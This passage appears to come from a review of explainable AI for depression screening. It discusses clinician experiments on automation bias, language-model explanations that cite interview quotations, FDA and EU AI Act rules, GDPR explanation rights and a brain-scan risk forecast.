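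Clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. Someone who always chose the recommended drug would have scored 0.667, far more than the clinicians did. Clinicians who were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who knew nothing about it. Yet clinicians who knew more about machine learning tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful.

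In *When is accuracy off-target?*, a letter about the experiment, McCradden (2021) argues that even the best systems will sometimes be wrong, so clinicians must be able to recognise and reject wrong predictions. Some ethics guidelines treat explainability as a core principle, but McCradden thinks the results suggest that explainability may fall short of that ideal.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a randomised experiment with 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. They were 73.0% accurate without AI. They then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw heat maps showing which parts of the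 chest X-ray the model had used.

The standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The heat maps may have helped a little in the biased cases, where the confidence interval for their effect ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, but even a 7.2-point gain would not have offset the 11.3-point loss.

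The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. To spot the bias, a doctor would have to realise that the model was using the bones to estimate the patient's age.

These results also provide the best case for explanations. If a share p of a hospital's patients receive biased predictions, the average change in accuracy without heat maps is 2.9(1 − p) − 11.3p percentage points, which is positive when p is below about 20%. With heat maps, the limit is about 33%. If the figures are right, heat maps would let a hospital tolerate more biased predictions before the tool lowered average accuracy. But the differences between the groups with and without heat maps are small compared with their margins of error.

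### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested a tool that reads a child's clinical notes and underlines sentences that match the DSM-5 criteria for autism, such as "He does not interact much with other children". The tool then suggests a diagnosis by counting the matched criteria. Twenty-one doctors and trainees each judged four real cases, two with the tool and two without.

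Participants were correct in 57% of cases with the tool and 67% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They were slightly more confident with the tool, and their confidence was high whether or not the tool was right. Most (90%) also said the tool was quick to learn, so a survey of users would have made it look successful.

When the tool was wrong, trainees made no correct decisions, while fully trained clinicians were correct 67% of the time. The published percentages imply that these figures come from only four decisions by trainees and six by fully trained clinicians. That is too few for a reliable estimate, though the contrast justifies a larger study. Clinicians in the experiment also never saw the suggested diagnosis without the underlining, so the results cannot show whether the underlined sentences made the trainees easier or harder to mislead.

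In *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025), who also developed the three-modality depression tool, simulated 480,000 decisions by psychologists about the E-DAIC interviews, without recruiting any clinicians. They report that a confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's suggestions by 23%. The simulated psychologists follow programmed probabilities that depend on the estimated risk, whether or not the estimate is right. The program also has a setting for how hard it is to reject a suggestion, and it turns unlikely rejections into acceptances, so part of the increase may come from this rule. A simulation can find software faults before a trial, but it cannot show how real psychologists behave.

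In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online therapy clinic who were using a model on invented patient records. The model used questionnaire answers to estimate which of four treatments, such as those for depression or panic disorder, suited a patient. The psychologists liked seeing which features counted for and against each prediction, because this resembled their own reasoning. They also valued plots of the model's uncertainty.

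The psychologists had limited trust in the model. They would use it for low-risk tasks such as screening before an interview, provided that it flagged suicide risk, and they wanted ongoing data on its performance. These conditions are sensible, but the interviews were about trust and did not test whether the explanations helped the psychologists choose the right treatment.

Experiments in other medical fields give mixed results. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied 28 health professionals who made decisions about breast cancer. High AI confidence scores increased their trust but led them to rely on the AI too much, and their diagnoses became less accurate.

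*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The further gain from the heat map was not statistically significant.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct AI recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. In 11 of the 57 studies, clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, although three of those 11 also reported problems such as overreliance.

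The benefit also depends on the format of the explanation and the clinician's experience. In research cited by *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, radiologists became more accurate with explanations of the features in a particular image than with general examples of each category. Another study in the same paper found that explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit. Explanations may therefore affect inexperienced clinicians' decisions most, improving them when the tool is right and, as the autism experiment suggests, worsening them when it is wrong.

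### How an explanation can increase automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the tool gave no prompt.

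The effect can be large even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

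An explanation could reduce this bias by exposing a bad reason for the score, but it can also increase it. If the woman in the screening example pauses because she is speaking her second language, "long pauses" in the report will still look like a sign of depression, and her doctor may feel that the explanation confirms the score.

The list also affects what the doctor looks for. A doctor who has just read about the woman's pauses will probably listen for pauses and notice them. If she has thyroid disease, it won't be on the list because the program has no data on it, and a busy doctor may not ask. An explanation can therefore contribute to an error of omission even if everything in it is true.

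*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to a tool when its output is hard to check. It also reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Explanations may also restore trust that a tool deserved to lose. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a study of conversational AI for medical diagnosis, cites research suggesting that good explanations can partly make up for the trust people lose when a system is unreliable. This is useful if the errors were rare accidents, but not if they were typical, because then the clinician was right to become suspicious.

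One way to limit the bias is to make users consider the evidence for themselves, which *Show me the evidence* lists as an alternative to explaining the AI. For example, a clinic could ask the doctor to record a judgement before seeing the program's score, and then compare the two. This takes extra time, and the doctor may still accept a persuasive wrong answer.

### Explanations organised by symptom

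Some developers have replaced lists of features with explanations closer to the way clinicians write and talk. *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses interviews to identify young people at high risk of psychosis. The program divides each interview into 15 symptom areas, such as suspiciousness and ideas of guilt. A language model rewrites each part in the third person, and a text classifier labels it as high-risk or healthy. The whole interview then receives the majority label.

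The classifier was about 91% accurate on interviews it had not seen, although 84% of the people in the full collection were at high risk, so always answering "high risk" would also score well. The program calculates SHAP values for the words and presents them in several ways. Twenty-eight psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants rated how interpretable each format was, from 1 to 5:

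| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of individual words | 2.18 |
| Text with influential words highlighted | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| Narrative about one symptom, with a quotation | 4.08 |
| Narratives about several symptoms | 4.21 |
| Sentence with the highest average attribution | 4.25 |
| Symptom chart and one narrative | 4.32 |

The experts clearly preferred symptoms and sentences to isolated words, but they had read in the questionnaire that the program was more than 90% accurate and that this was "very exciting", which may have made their ratings more generous. They rated the formats without using them to assess anyone, so the study measured preference. One expert was unsure whether the program had read the whole transcript or only a summary, which suggests that an explanation can seem clear to people who do not know what the model used.

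A second language model writes the narratives, which adds a source of error, just as using a model to turn an attribution table into prose does. An automated check found that 6.76% of the statements in the narratives contradicted their source. The experts rated the single sentence extracted from the classifier's input text about as highly as the narratives. Developers may therefore be able to give clinicians something readable without using another model to elaborate on it.

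### Language models that cite evidence

Other systems replace attribution scores with language models that cite what a person said or did. In *DepressionAgent*, separate language-model agents describe the words, the sound and the video. One agent then looks for signs of depression, another looks for explanations other than depression, and a third weighs the two. If the system first concludes that the risk is low, another agent rereads the transcript to check for missed signs.

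The five psychiatrists reviewed 30 cases without knowing the correct labels. On average, they rated the system's reasoning 3.71 out of 5 for coherence, slightly higher than for relevance and clinical utility. Their individual ratings differed widely, with agreement of only 0.07 and 0.29 on two of the scales, where 1 means perfect agreement. For two of the system's reasoning steps, at least half of the reviewers called the step reasonable in 20 of 22 cases, but they again agreed little on individual cases.

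The reviewers' written comments are more informative than the averages. They found three kinds of error:

- **Wrong source.** A video included a general educational remark about suicide risk, and the system treated it as the speaker's own experience.
- **Missed context.** Someone complained of sleeping badly in an uncomfortable bed, and the system recorded a persistent sleep problem.
- **Too much meaning.** The system interpreted watering eyes as distress and a naturally quiet voice as a sign of slowing.

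The first error could have serious consequences if a clinic treated the person as suicidal. A psychiatrist can find it in seconds by reading the passage.

*HiMA-MDD* cites interview passages for and against each PHQ-8 symptom score. A separate agent looks for weak or conflicting evidence and can trigger one revision. The paper reports no evaluation by clinicians, but it includes an example that readers can check.

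In that example, the system scored a participant's feelings of failure as 2 ("more than half the days") and cited three passages about guilt, past mistakes and a difficult relationship with family. The score was correct, since the participant had given the same answer on the questionnaire. But none of the passages shows how often the participant had felt like a failure in the past two weeks. The system described the statements as "frequent", apparently because there were several of them.

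### Is a quotation better evidence than a score?

A quotation is useful because a clinician can compare it with the recording. If the tool had reported only "+0.25 for text", nobody could have discovered that the 0.25 came from a general remark about suicide. A patient's statement is also evidence in its own right. If a woman says she no longer enjoys seeing her friends, her doctor can ask when this began, regardless of how the program scored the sentence.

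In a long interview, a program can often find a quotation that sounds hopeless even if the person isn't depressed. Suppose a person without depression gives 80 answers, and each independently has a 3% chance of sounding hopeless when read alone. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97^80, or about 91%. Systems that also search for contrary evidence, such as DepressionAgent and HiMA-MDD, offer some protection, but a clinician still needs to see the surrounding conversation.

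CHiRPE shows how selection can work in practice. It prompts a language model for a quotation that illustrates the symptom and supports the finding. In the published example, the narrative describes intense guilt at least once a week, but the quotation below it is about wishing one had acted differently and doesn't mention guilt or how often the feeling occurs. A hurried reader could take the quotation as proof of the whole narrative.

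More fundamentally, the quotation and the written rationale may not reflect what produced the rating. CHiRPE's classifier processed a third-person rewrite of the patient's words rather than the version the clinician sees. In HiMA-MDD, a separate statistical model adjusts the item scores after the agents have finished. This improved accuracy from 45 to 47 of the 56 test participants, but it doesn't change the written evidence. A clinician could therefore read a justification for a score of 2 beside a final score of 1.

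A rationale can also be based on the answer it is supposed to justify. *Dynamic Summary Generation for Interpretable Multimodal Depression Detection* (Teng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model first decides whether someone is depressed. A language model then receives this label and writes a fuller summary that includes possible causes of depression. If the first model wrongly labels someone as depressed, the language model is asked to find causes for an illness the person does not have. The summary then helps determine the severity score, so the mistake can affect that score too.

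There is good evidence that written reasoning affects the result in some systems. DepressionAgent's accuracy on one set of videos rose from 69% to 92% as the researchers added its stages of argument and review. But when the system reconsidered cases in which the words and the behaviour conflicted, it corrected 111 wrong answers and made 59 right ones wrong. Both kinds of revision came with written reasons, so a clinician would have had to work out which revisions were correct.

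Researchers could test whether a particular quotation influenced a rating by deleting it and running the system again. *DepressionAgent* reports a similar test on whole categories of text. Removing every sentence that contained explicit depression-related terms reduced accuracy from 92% to 87%, so those sentences mattered as a group, but most results did not depend on them.

An accurate quotation with its speaker and context helps a doctor understand a patient more than an attribution score does. Attribution scores have an advantage for developers trying to understand a model, because a known calculation connects them to its output. To find out which format leads to better diagnoses, researchers would still have to give clinicians the same cases with a risk score alone, with attributions added, or with quotations added, and include enough wrong risk scores to see which clinicians reject them.

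## What explanations does the law require?

Clinics and developers may have to provide explanations even if these don't improve diagnoses. In the United States, the quality of an explanation can affect whether software counts as a medical device. In the European Union, clinics must receive certain information about high-risk AI, and patients also have some rights. But a duty to explain an output doesn't itself require anyone to show that the output is correct.

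### The US exemption for decision-support software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some programs that support health professionals' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from January, sets out how the agency interprets this exemption. It is not binding, but it shows which software the agency intends to regulate. A program must meet all four criteria to be exempt. The last two columns apply them to two kinds of depression tool:

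| Criterion | Voice and face screening | Tool that uses only medical records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a measuring system | Fails | Can pass |
| 2. Displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms or test results | Fails | Can pass |
| 3. Supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement | Fails if it gives a specific diagnosis | Can pass if it offers options |
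| 4. Lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation | Cannot make up for failing the others | Depends on what the developer discloses |

The closest example in the guidance is software that diagnoses bronchitis or a sinus infection from the sound of people coughing or reciting certain sentences. The FDA classes it as a device because it analyses a signal or pattern, and says it also fails the second and third criteria. Software that screens for depression from a person's voice does much the same thing, so even a perfect explanation would not exempt it. Screening from face video probably isn't exempt either, because the agency counts an ordinary picture as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose.

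Other inputs are harder to classify. The FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern, and it would regulate software that checks a patient's glucose readings every 30 minutes. But it would exempt a program that uses a lung patient's age and average daily step count to suggest follow-up options, if the program adequately explains the basis for its suggestions. A depression tool that used average steps might therefore pass the first criterion, while one that analysed continuous heart rate would fail. A transcript falls between the two, since a patient's description of symptoms is medical information but the transcript begins as a recording.

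Suppose instead that a program reads a patient's PHQ-9 score, diagnoses and prescriptions from the clinic's records and gives the doctor a list of next steps to consider, such as a full interview or a thyroid test. This program can meet the first three criteria, but it would fail the third if it sent its recommendations to the patient, because the exemption covers only software for health professionals.

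The January guidance also relaxes the third criterion. If only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. This covers, for example, a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted the risk for the next 24 hours, it would remain under FDA oversight. By the same reasoning, a program that warns that a patient may attempt suicide within a day would be a device even if it used only records. *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) calls the January revisions "more measured than some had anticipated".

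### Reviewing the basis for a recommendation

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians four things:

- what the software is for, and which users and patients it is meant for
- which data it needs, why they are relevant and how good they must be
- how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including whose data they used and what the clinical studies found
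- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected data

The agency recommends this however complex the software is, and even if it is proprietary. It also warns against overloading clinicians with information.

Most of this information is about the whole model, so an attribution list for one patient could not supply it. Attributions are more relevant to the last item, because the FDA thinks it helps clinicians to understand "how the logic was applied for the patient". The agency's examples are simpler, such as matching a patient's data to the criteria in a treatment guideline. The FDA also wants recommendations to be based on information whose meaning the clinician can understand. Average pause length would qualify, but a measure of the shape of a sound's spectrum probably would not.

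The FDA wants clinicians to see where data are missing. An attribution report with phantom attribution, which Kamalov measured in dementia prediction, would hide those gaps.

One example in the FDA's guidance comes close to requiring attributions. A program reads a patient's medical record, including her latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and told clinicians its purpose and intended users. The FDA still classes it as a device because clinicians cannot tell which information it takes from the record, whether the developers tested it on separate and representative data, or what "the key variables that influenced the recommendations" were.

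A developer could use SHAP to identify those variables, but this would fix only one of the three faults. The guidance does not say how to identify key variables or test whether a list of them is faithful. A clinician could therefore receive a list that looks complete and still not know that one feature was a suppressor, or that the ranking would change if the developer retrained the model.

In another example, the clinician lacks information that attributions would not supply. A program ranks depression treatments for a patient by comparing the patient's diagnosis and demographics with outcomes in a database of clinical studies. The clinician knows which facts the program took from the record, but the program does not provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient or give the treatments' warnings. The FDA therefore classes it as a device. It would exempt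 a very similar program for cancer drugs that does provide these things, because the clinician can read the evidence and disagree with the ranking.

The agency links the fourth criterion to automation bias because it wants clinicians to rely mainly on their own judgement. It therefore does not think software for urgent decisions can meet the criterion. Experiments give reason to doubt that a list of features protects clinicians from wrong advice, even when they have time to read it.

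Software that fails the fourth criterion is still legal, but it is a device, so the developer may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective. This part of US law therefore makes an explanation that clinicians can review a condition for avoiding device regulation, not a requirement for every tool.

### What the FDA's advisers said about diagnosis

In November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the agency had already authorised aids for assessing ADHD and diagnosing autism, but no generative AI device for a mental health condition. Jay Gupta, an FDA official, listed risks of diagnostic tools, including inaccurate results, misinterpretation and delay in detecting a crisis. Gupta said the agency's assessment depends on factors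 such as the tool's role in diagnosis, its data sources and how much its users are involved.

The committee then considered a hypothetical app, available without a prescription, that would diagnose and treat major depression in people whom no clinician had assessed. Members said that an accurate diagnosis requires ruling out other medical and psychiatric conditions, judging severity and detecting suicide risk. They thought that the AI systems of the time could not do this reliably. Before such an app could reach the market, they wanted:

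- close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses
- validated ways to rule out other conditions
- extensive data from randomised trials
- a way to stop the app or refer the user when the result is uncertain or the risk is high

For an app that covered several mood-related conditions, they set an even higher bar, including validated biomarkers from several modalities.

All of these requirements concern results in patients. According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), members also wanted the label for a prescription therapy app to describe the data used to study the app and how its developers had shown that it works. Several members thought information about the underlying AI model could help too. Neither summary mentions feature attributions. The committee was discussing products with far more independence than a screening tool that refers people to a doctor,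 so the FDA might accept less evidence for screening.

### Kintsugi's attempt at authorisation

Grace Chang, founder and chief executive of Kintsugi, was one of the public speakers at the meeting. Her company had spent years developing software that screens for depression and anxiety from the sound of a person's voice, not the words. She told the committee that such tools could offer objective, repeatable screening.

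The company had published evidence for this. Mazur, Costantino and Tom (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, tested an earlier version on recordings of at least 25 seconds from 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada. The reference standard was a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more. Sensitivity was 71.3% and specificity was 73.5%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. A positive result would therefore raise a 10% chance of reaching the PHQ-9 cut-off to about 23%. The tool marked 20% of cases as uncertain and recommended that a clinician evaluate them.

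The later model came with little explanation. In *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, Abramenko, Stein and Vaz describe a neural network based on OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper. It is probably the open-source model that Wiley and colleagues tested on pregnant women. Its labels came from questionnaires that participants completed either alone or with a clinician. The model outputs one score for depression and one for anxiety, without attributions. Hart (2026) reports in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* that Kintsugi never publicly detailed which features drove its models' predictions.

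Kintsugi wanted authorisation through the FDA's De Novo pathway, which is for new types of device of low to moderate risk. In *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, the slides for her testimony, Chang lists four one-hour meetings with the agency about the planned application:

| Year | Topics |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Use of the De Novo pathway; the reference standard |
| 2023 | Intended use; the reference standard; pilot results; design of the main trial |
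| 2024 | Minimum sensitivity and specificity; statistical plan; how to settle diagnoses in the main trial |
| 2025 | Design of studies on clinical usefulness, precision and how people use the device |

The reference standard was discussed in the first two meetings, and accuracy in the third. The list does not include explanations of individual results, although the studies of how people use the device might have covered how clinicians understood its output.

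The main trial used a stronger standard than the published study. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, the company planned to compare the device with clinicians' structured diagnostic interviews in up to 1,000 adults. The trial excluded heavy smokers and people with voice disorders, Parkinson's disease or a history of stroke. Those exclusions make it easier to tell whether depression affects the voice. But clinics treat such people, and the trial could not show how often the device would wrongly detect depression from their voices.

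In the slides, Chang also mentions a lower bound of 75% for both sensitivity and specificity, and defends a tool that gives no clear result for 35% of people. The code released with the model excludes unclear results from both figures. If the trial did the same, and people with depression were as likely as others to get an unclear result, a tool with 75% sensitivity would flag only 0.65 × 0.75, or about 49%, of those with depression. Chang argued that this would still be a great improvement, because clinicians screen for mental health problems in fewer than 4% of US primary care visits.

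Kintsugi never received authorisation. It announced on 11 February 2026 that it was closing its commercial business (AI Directory, 2026). Accounts differ on how far the application had got. Chang's slides describe the trial as part of the company's "FDA De Novo submission", which sounds as if the company had already applied. Kintsugi's closing statement says it had "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance", which could even suggest that it had succeeded.

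The best evidence suggests that the company had not applied. The FDA's minutes of the November meeting, approved by the committee's chair, call the submission "upcoming". BiotechHunter's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study*, another copy of the registry entry, gives 30 November 2025 as the planned end of the trial, more than three weeks after Chang spoke. Hart, who interviewed Chang, reports that the company ran out of money "waiting for its final submission". Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) states that Kintsugi never filed. Innolitics sells regulatory advice and gives no source, but its account fits the minutes.

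The company may have applied between November and February, since the FDA does not publish the De Novo requests it declines, but none of these accounts reports a refusal. The case therefore shows that seeking a decision was slow and expensive, but not that the FDA found the tool inaccurate or its explanations inadequate. Failory's *4 years in limbo* reports that the company spent more than $16 million on FDA work and needed another $1–4 million to finish. Hart adds that government shutdowns slowed the process.

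Innolitics suggests that Kintsugi might have survived if it had used the decision-support exemption, as other companies do. The FDA's example of recorded coughs and sentences makes that doubtful, because Kintsugi's device also analysed sound. Marketing it as a wellness product would have meant giving up the claim to detect depression, which was the device's purpose.

The company instead released most of its technology for anyone to use. Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, told Hart that open-source releases often lack the detailed records of training and testing that regulators expect. Hart adds that employers or insurers could use the model without medical safeguards. Chang thinks the technology is more likely to be underused than misused.

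### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for AI in general, with the strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI medical devices that need approval from an independent body before sale. EU device law normally requires such approval for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the screening program in the woman's clinic would almost certainly be high-risk.

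Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its deployer, here the clinic, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits. "Where applicable", they must also describe any ability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output, and how well it works for particular groups. A developer could use attributions to meet part of this requirement, but Article 13 does not prescribe any method. Calibration and clear test results might help a doctor interpret an output of 0.60 more than a SHAP plot would.

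Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. The article's mention of "interpretation tools and methods" as something to take into account is probably the strongest support for attributions in the Act. However, the article's purpose is effective oversight, so a developer would have reason to check that an attribution report helps doctors reject wrong results.

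These requirements are not yet in force. Under the 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, they will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Articles 13 and 14 would not apply to them directly, so the duties could change again.

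Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on a high-risk system, have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and, in their view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This seems to be what a patient would want after a disputed screening result.

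But Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, and being a medical device does not by itself put a system on that list. The list includes some health care uses, such as deciding who is eligible for public health services, setting health insurance prices and prioritising emergency patients. An ordinary screening program in a clinic would therefore fall outside Article 86 unless it also belonged to a listed category, such as emotion recognition.

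### Does depression screening count as emotion recognition?

The AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which include measurements of the face and voice. A program that infers sadness from a person's facial expression fits this definition. It is less clear whether a program that estimates the person's PHQ-9 score does, because the score measures depression, a disorder whose symptoms include poor sleep and loss of appetite. A tool that analyses only written text would not fit, since text is not biometric data.

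Since February 2025, the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission interprets the exception narrowly and gives a system for detecting burnout or depression at work as an example of what remains prohibited. The guidelines are not binding, but an employer in the EU who used a voice model such as Kintsugi's to monitor staff would take a serious legal risk, whatever explanation came with the scores.

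The example also implies that the Commission regards inferring depression as a form of emotion recognition, at least in some settings. If courts apply the same view to clinics, a voice or face screening program would fall under Annex III as well as the rules for medical devices. Patients could then use Article 86, and the clinic would have to tell them that an emotion recognition system was operating. Developers could reply that their programs detect signs of illness, not emotions, but this would be harder to defend for a tool whose attribution report lists "sad facial expression".

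### The right to an explanation under data protection law

Patients may also be able to get an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects.

A positive screening result often leads to an interview, after which a doctor decides what to do, so the GDPR right would be unlikely to apply. But if a clinic offers assessments only to people who score above the cut-off, someone with a negative result may never meet a doctor. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. A patient whom the clinic turned away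 could argue that their screening score was such a decision.

In a February 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court explained what a person can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

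The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data. This is closer to a counterfactual explanation than to a Shapley value. The woman cannot work out from her attribution of +0.25 for voice what change would have taken her below the cut-off. A clinic would come closer to the Court's suggestion by telling her that pauses half a second shorter would have produced a negative result.

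An explanation of how a clinic obtained a patient's score could help her challenge a mistake, for example by pointing out that she was speaking her second language. But the explanation would be just as valid in law if the program had learned to recognise a particular microphone. The GDPR separately requires personal data to be accurate, but explaining how a clinic obtained a score does not show that the score is accurate.

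### What researchers should report

Scientific reporting guidelines have no legal force, but many journals expect authors to follow them. In *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024), Collins, Moons and colleagues provide a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. Several items address weaknesses that an attribution plot can hide:

| What researchers should report | Why it matters for depression screening |
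|---|---|
| How and when they assessed the outcome, and whether they did so in the same way across social groups | Shows whether "depression" means a questionnaire score or a diagnosis |
| Any steps to keep the people assessing the outcome from being influenced by other information | Helps to reveal diagnoses that depended on the predictors |
| How they handled missing data | Shows when a substitute value could have received an attribution |
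| Performance with confidence intervals, including in key subgroups | Shows whether a small test group or an average hides poor results |
| The full model, or another way for outsiders to obtain predictions | Lets other teams test it on new patients |
| How users should handle poor or unavailable input data | Tells a clinic what to do about a noisy recording |

The checklist does not require feature attributions, so a study could follow it completely without SHAP plots. A study could also include many SHAP plots and still omit most of what the checklist covers. Following the checklist gives readers what they need to judge the evidence, though it does not make a model accurate.

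### Do attributions count as proof of validity?

None of these rules requires feature attributions by name. The FDA's mammography example comes closest, because it treats missing information about key variables as a fault. Under the AI Act, attributions are one possible way to help a clinic interpret an output. Under the GDPR, a plain statement of what would have changed the result may be more useful to a patient than attributions.

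None of the rules accept an attribution as proof that a tool works, either. In the EU, developers of medical software must carry out a clinical evaluation. European guidance divides the evidence for this into three parts: a valid association between the software's output and the condition, reliable technical performance, and good clinical performance in the intended patients. To show the first for a depression screening tool, a developer needs to compare the tool's scores with diagnoses. If attributions showed that the model relies on long pauses, studies linking pauses with depression would support using pauses as an input, but they wouldn't show that the score itself is associated with depression.

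## Can model-derived indicators help find the causes of illness?

Even a well-established link between long pauses and depression would not show what causes depression. To study causes, researchers often use a cohort, a large group of people whom they examine and then follow for years. They can use a model-derived indicator (a model's score or a feature with a high attribution) to choose which measurements to investigate further. They can also run the model on everyone in the cohort and treat its score as a diagnosis, instead of interviewing thousands of people. Any misdiagnoses then become part of the published result, whereas a badly chosen measurement only wastes a follow-up study.

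De Oliveira, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Methods and Omics for Mental Illness Diagnosis*, expect AI to find otherwise hidden markers in genetic, protein and metabolic data. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence predicts adolescent mental health risk before symptoms emerge* describes a "mechanism-driven" model that predicts risk from sleep problems, family difficulties and stressful childhood experiences instead of current symptoms. Ranking those inputs could suggest which to study first. But the researchers chose them because they might be causes, so a high rank would not confirm that an input is a cause.

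### A forecast from brain scans

Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning reveals a neurocomputational mechanism predicting depression risk in adolescents*, derived an indicator from brain scans and proposed a mechanism to explain it. They used scans of 1,332 participants in IMAGEN, a European cohort, taken at age 19 while the participants watched films of angry, happy and neutral faces. For each person, a neural network compressed the difference between the visual areas' responses to angry and neutral faces into 256 numbers.

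The researchers compared these numbers with the workings of a second network, trained to recognise emotions in faces. During training, abstract concepts of emotion constrained what this network learned from the pictures. The researchers could vary the constraint's strength from 0 to 2, and the network worked best at 1. With a much stronger constraint, it more often labelled neutral faces as angry or sad. The researchers gave each participant one score for how closely their brain response resembled this "overregularized" network and another for how closely it resembled the network at its best.

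Lu and colleagues tested the forecast on the 725 participants who had no clinically relevant emotional symptoms at 19, predicting their symptoms at 23. Sex, research site, handedness and family stress explained 18.9% of the variation in symptoms. Adding the two brain scores raised this to 20.2%. With these scores, the model also separated the 195 people with the most symptoms from the rest with an area under the curve of 0.771, more than 0.045 higher than without them.

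The outcome was a combined score for symptoms of depression, generalised anxiety, specific phobia and eating disorders, not a diagnosis of depression. But Du (2026) reported in *Chinese scientists develop 'brain-reading' AI model to help predict depression risk* that the model predicted who was more likely to "develop depression".

Another problem is that the comparison model did not include symptom scores at 19. The researchers excluded people whose estimated chance of a disorder was 50% or higher, but someone with a 15% chance could stay in the study. People with mild symptoms at 19 are likely to have more symptoms at 23 than others, and the brain scores were related to symptoms at 19. The scan may therefore have partly detected mild symptoms that a questionnaire could have found more cheaply.

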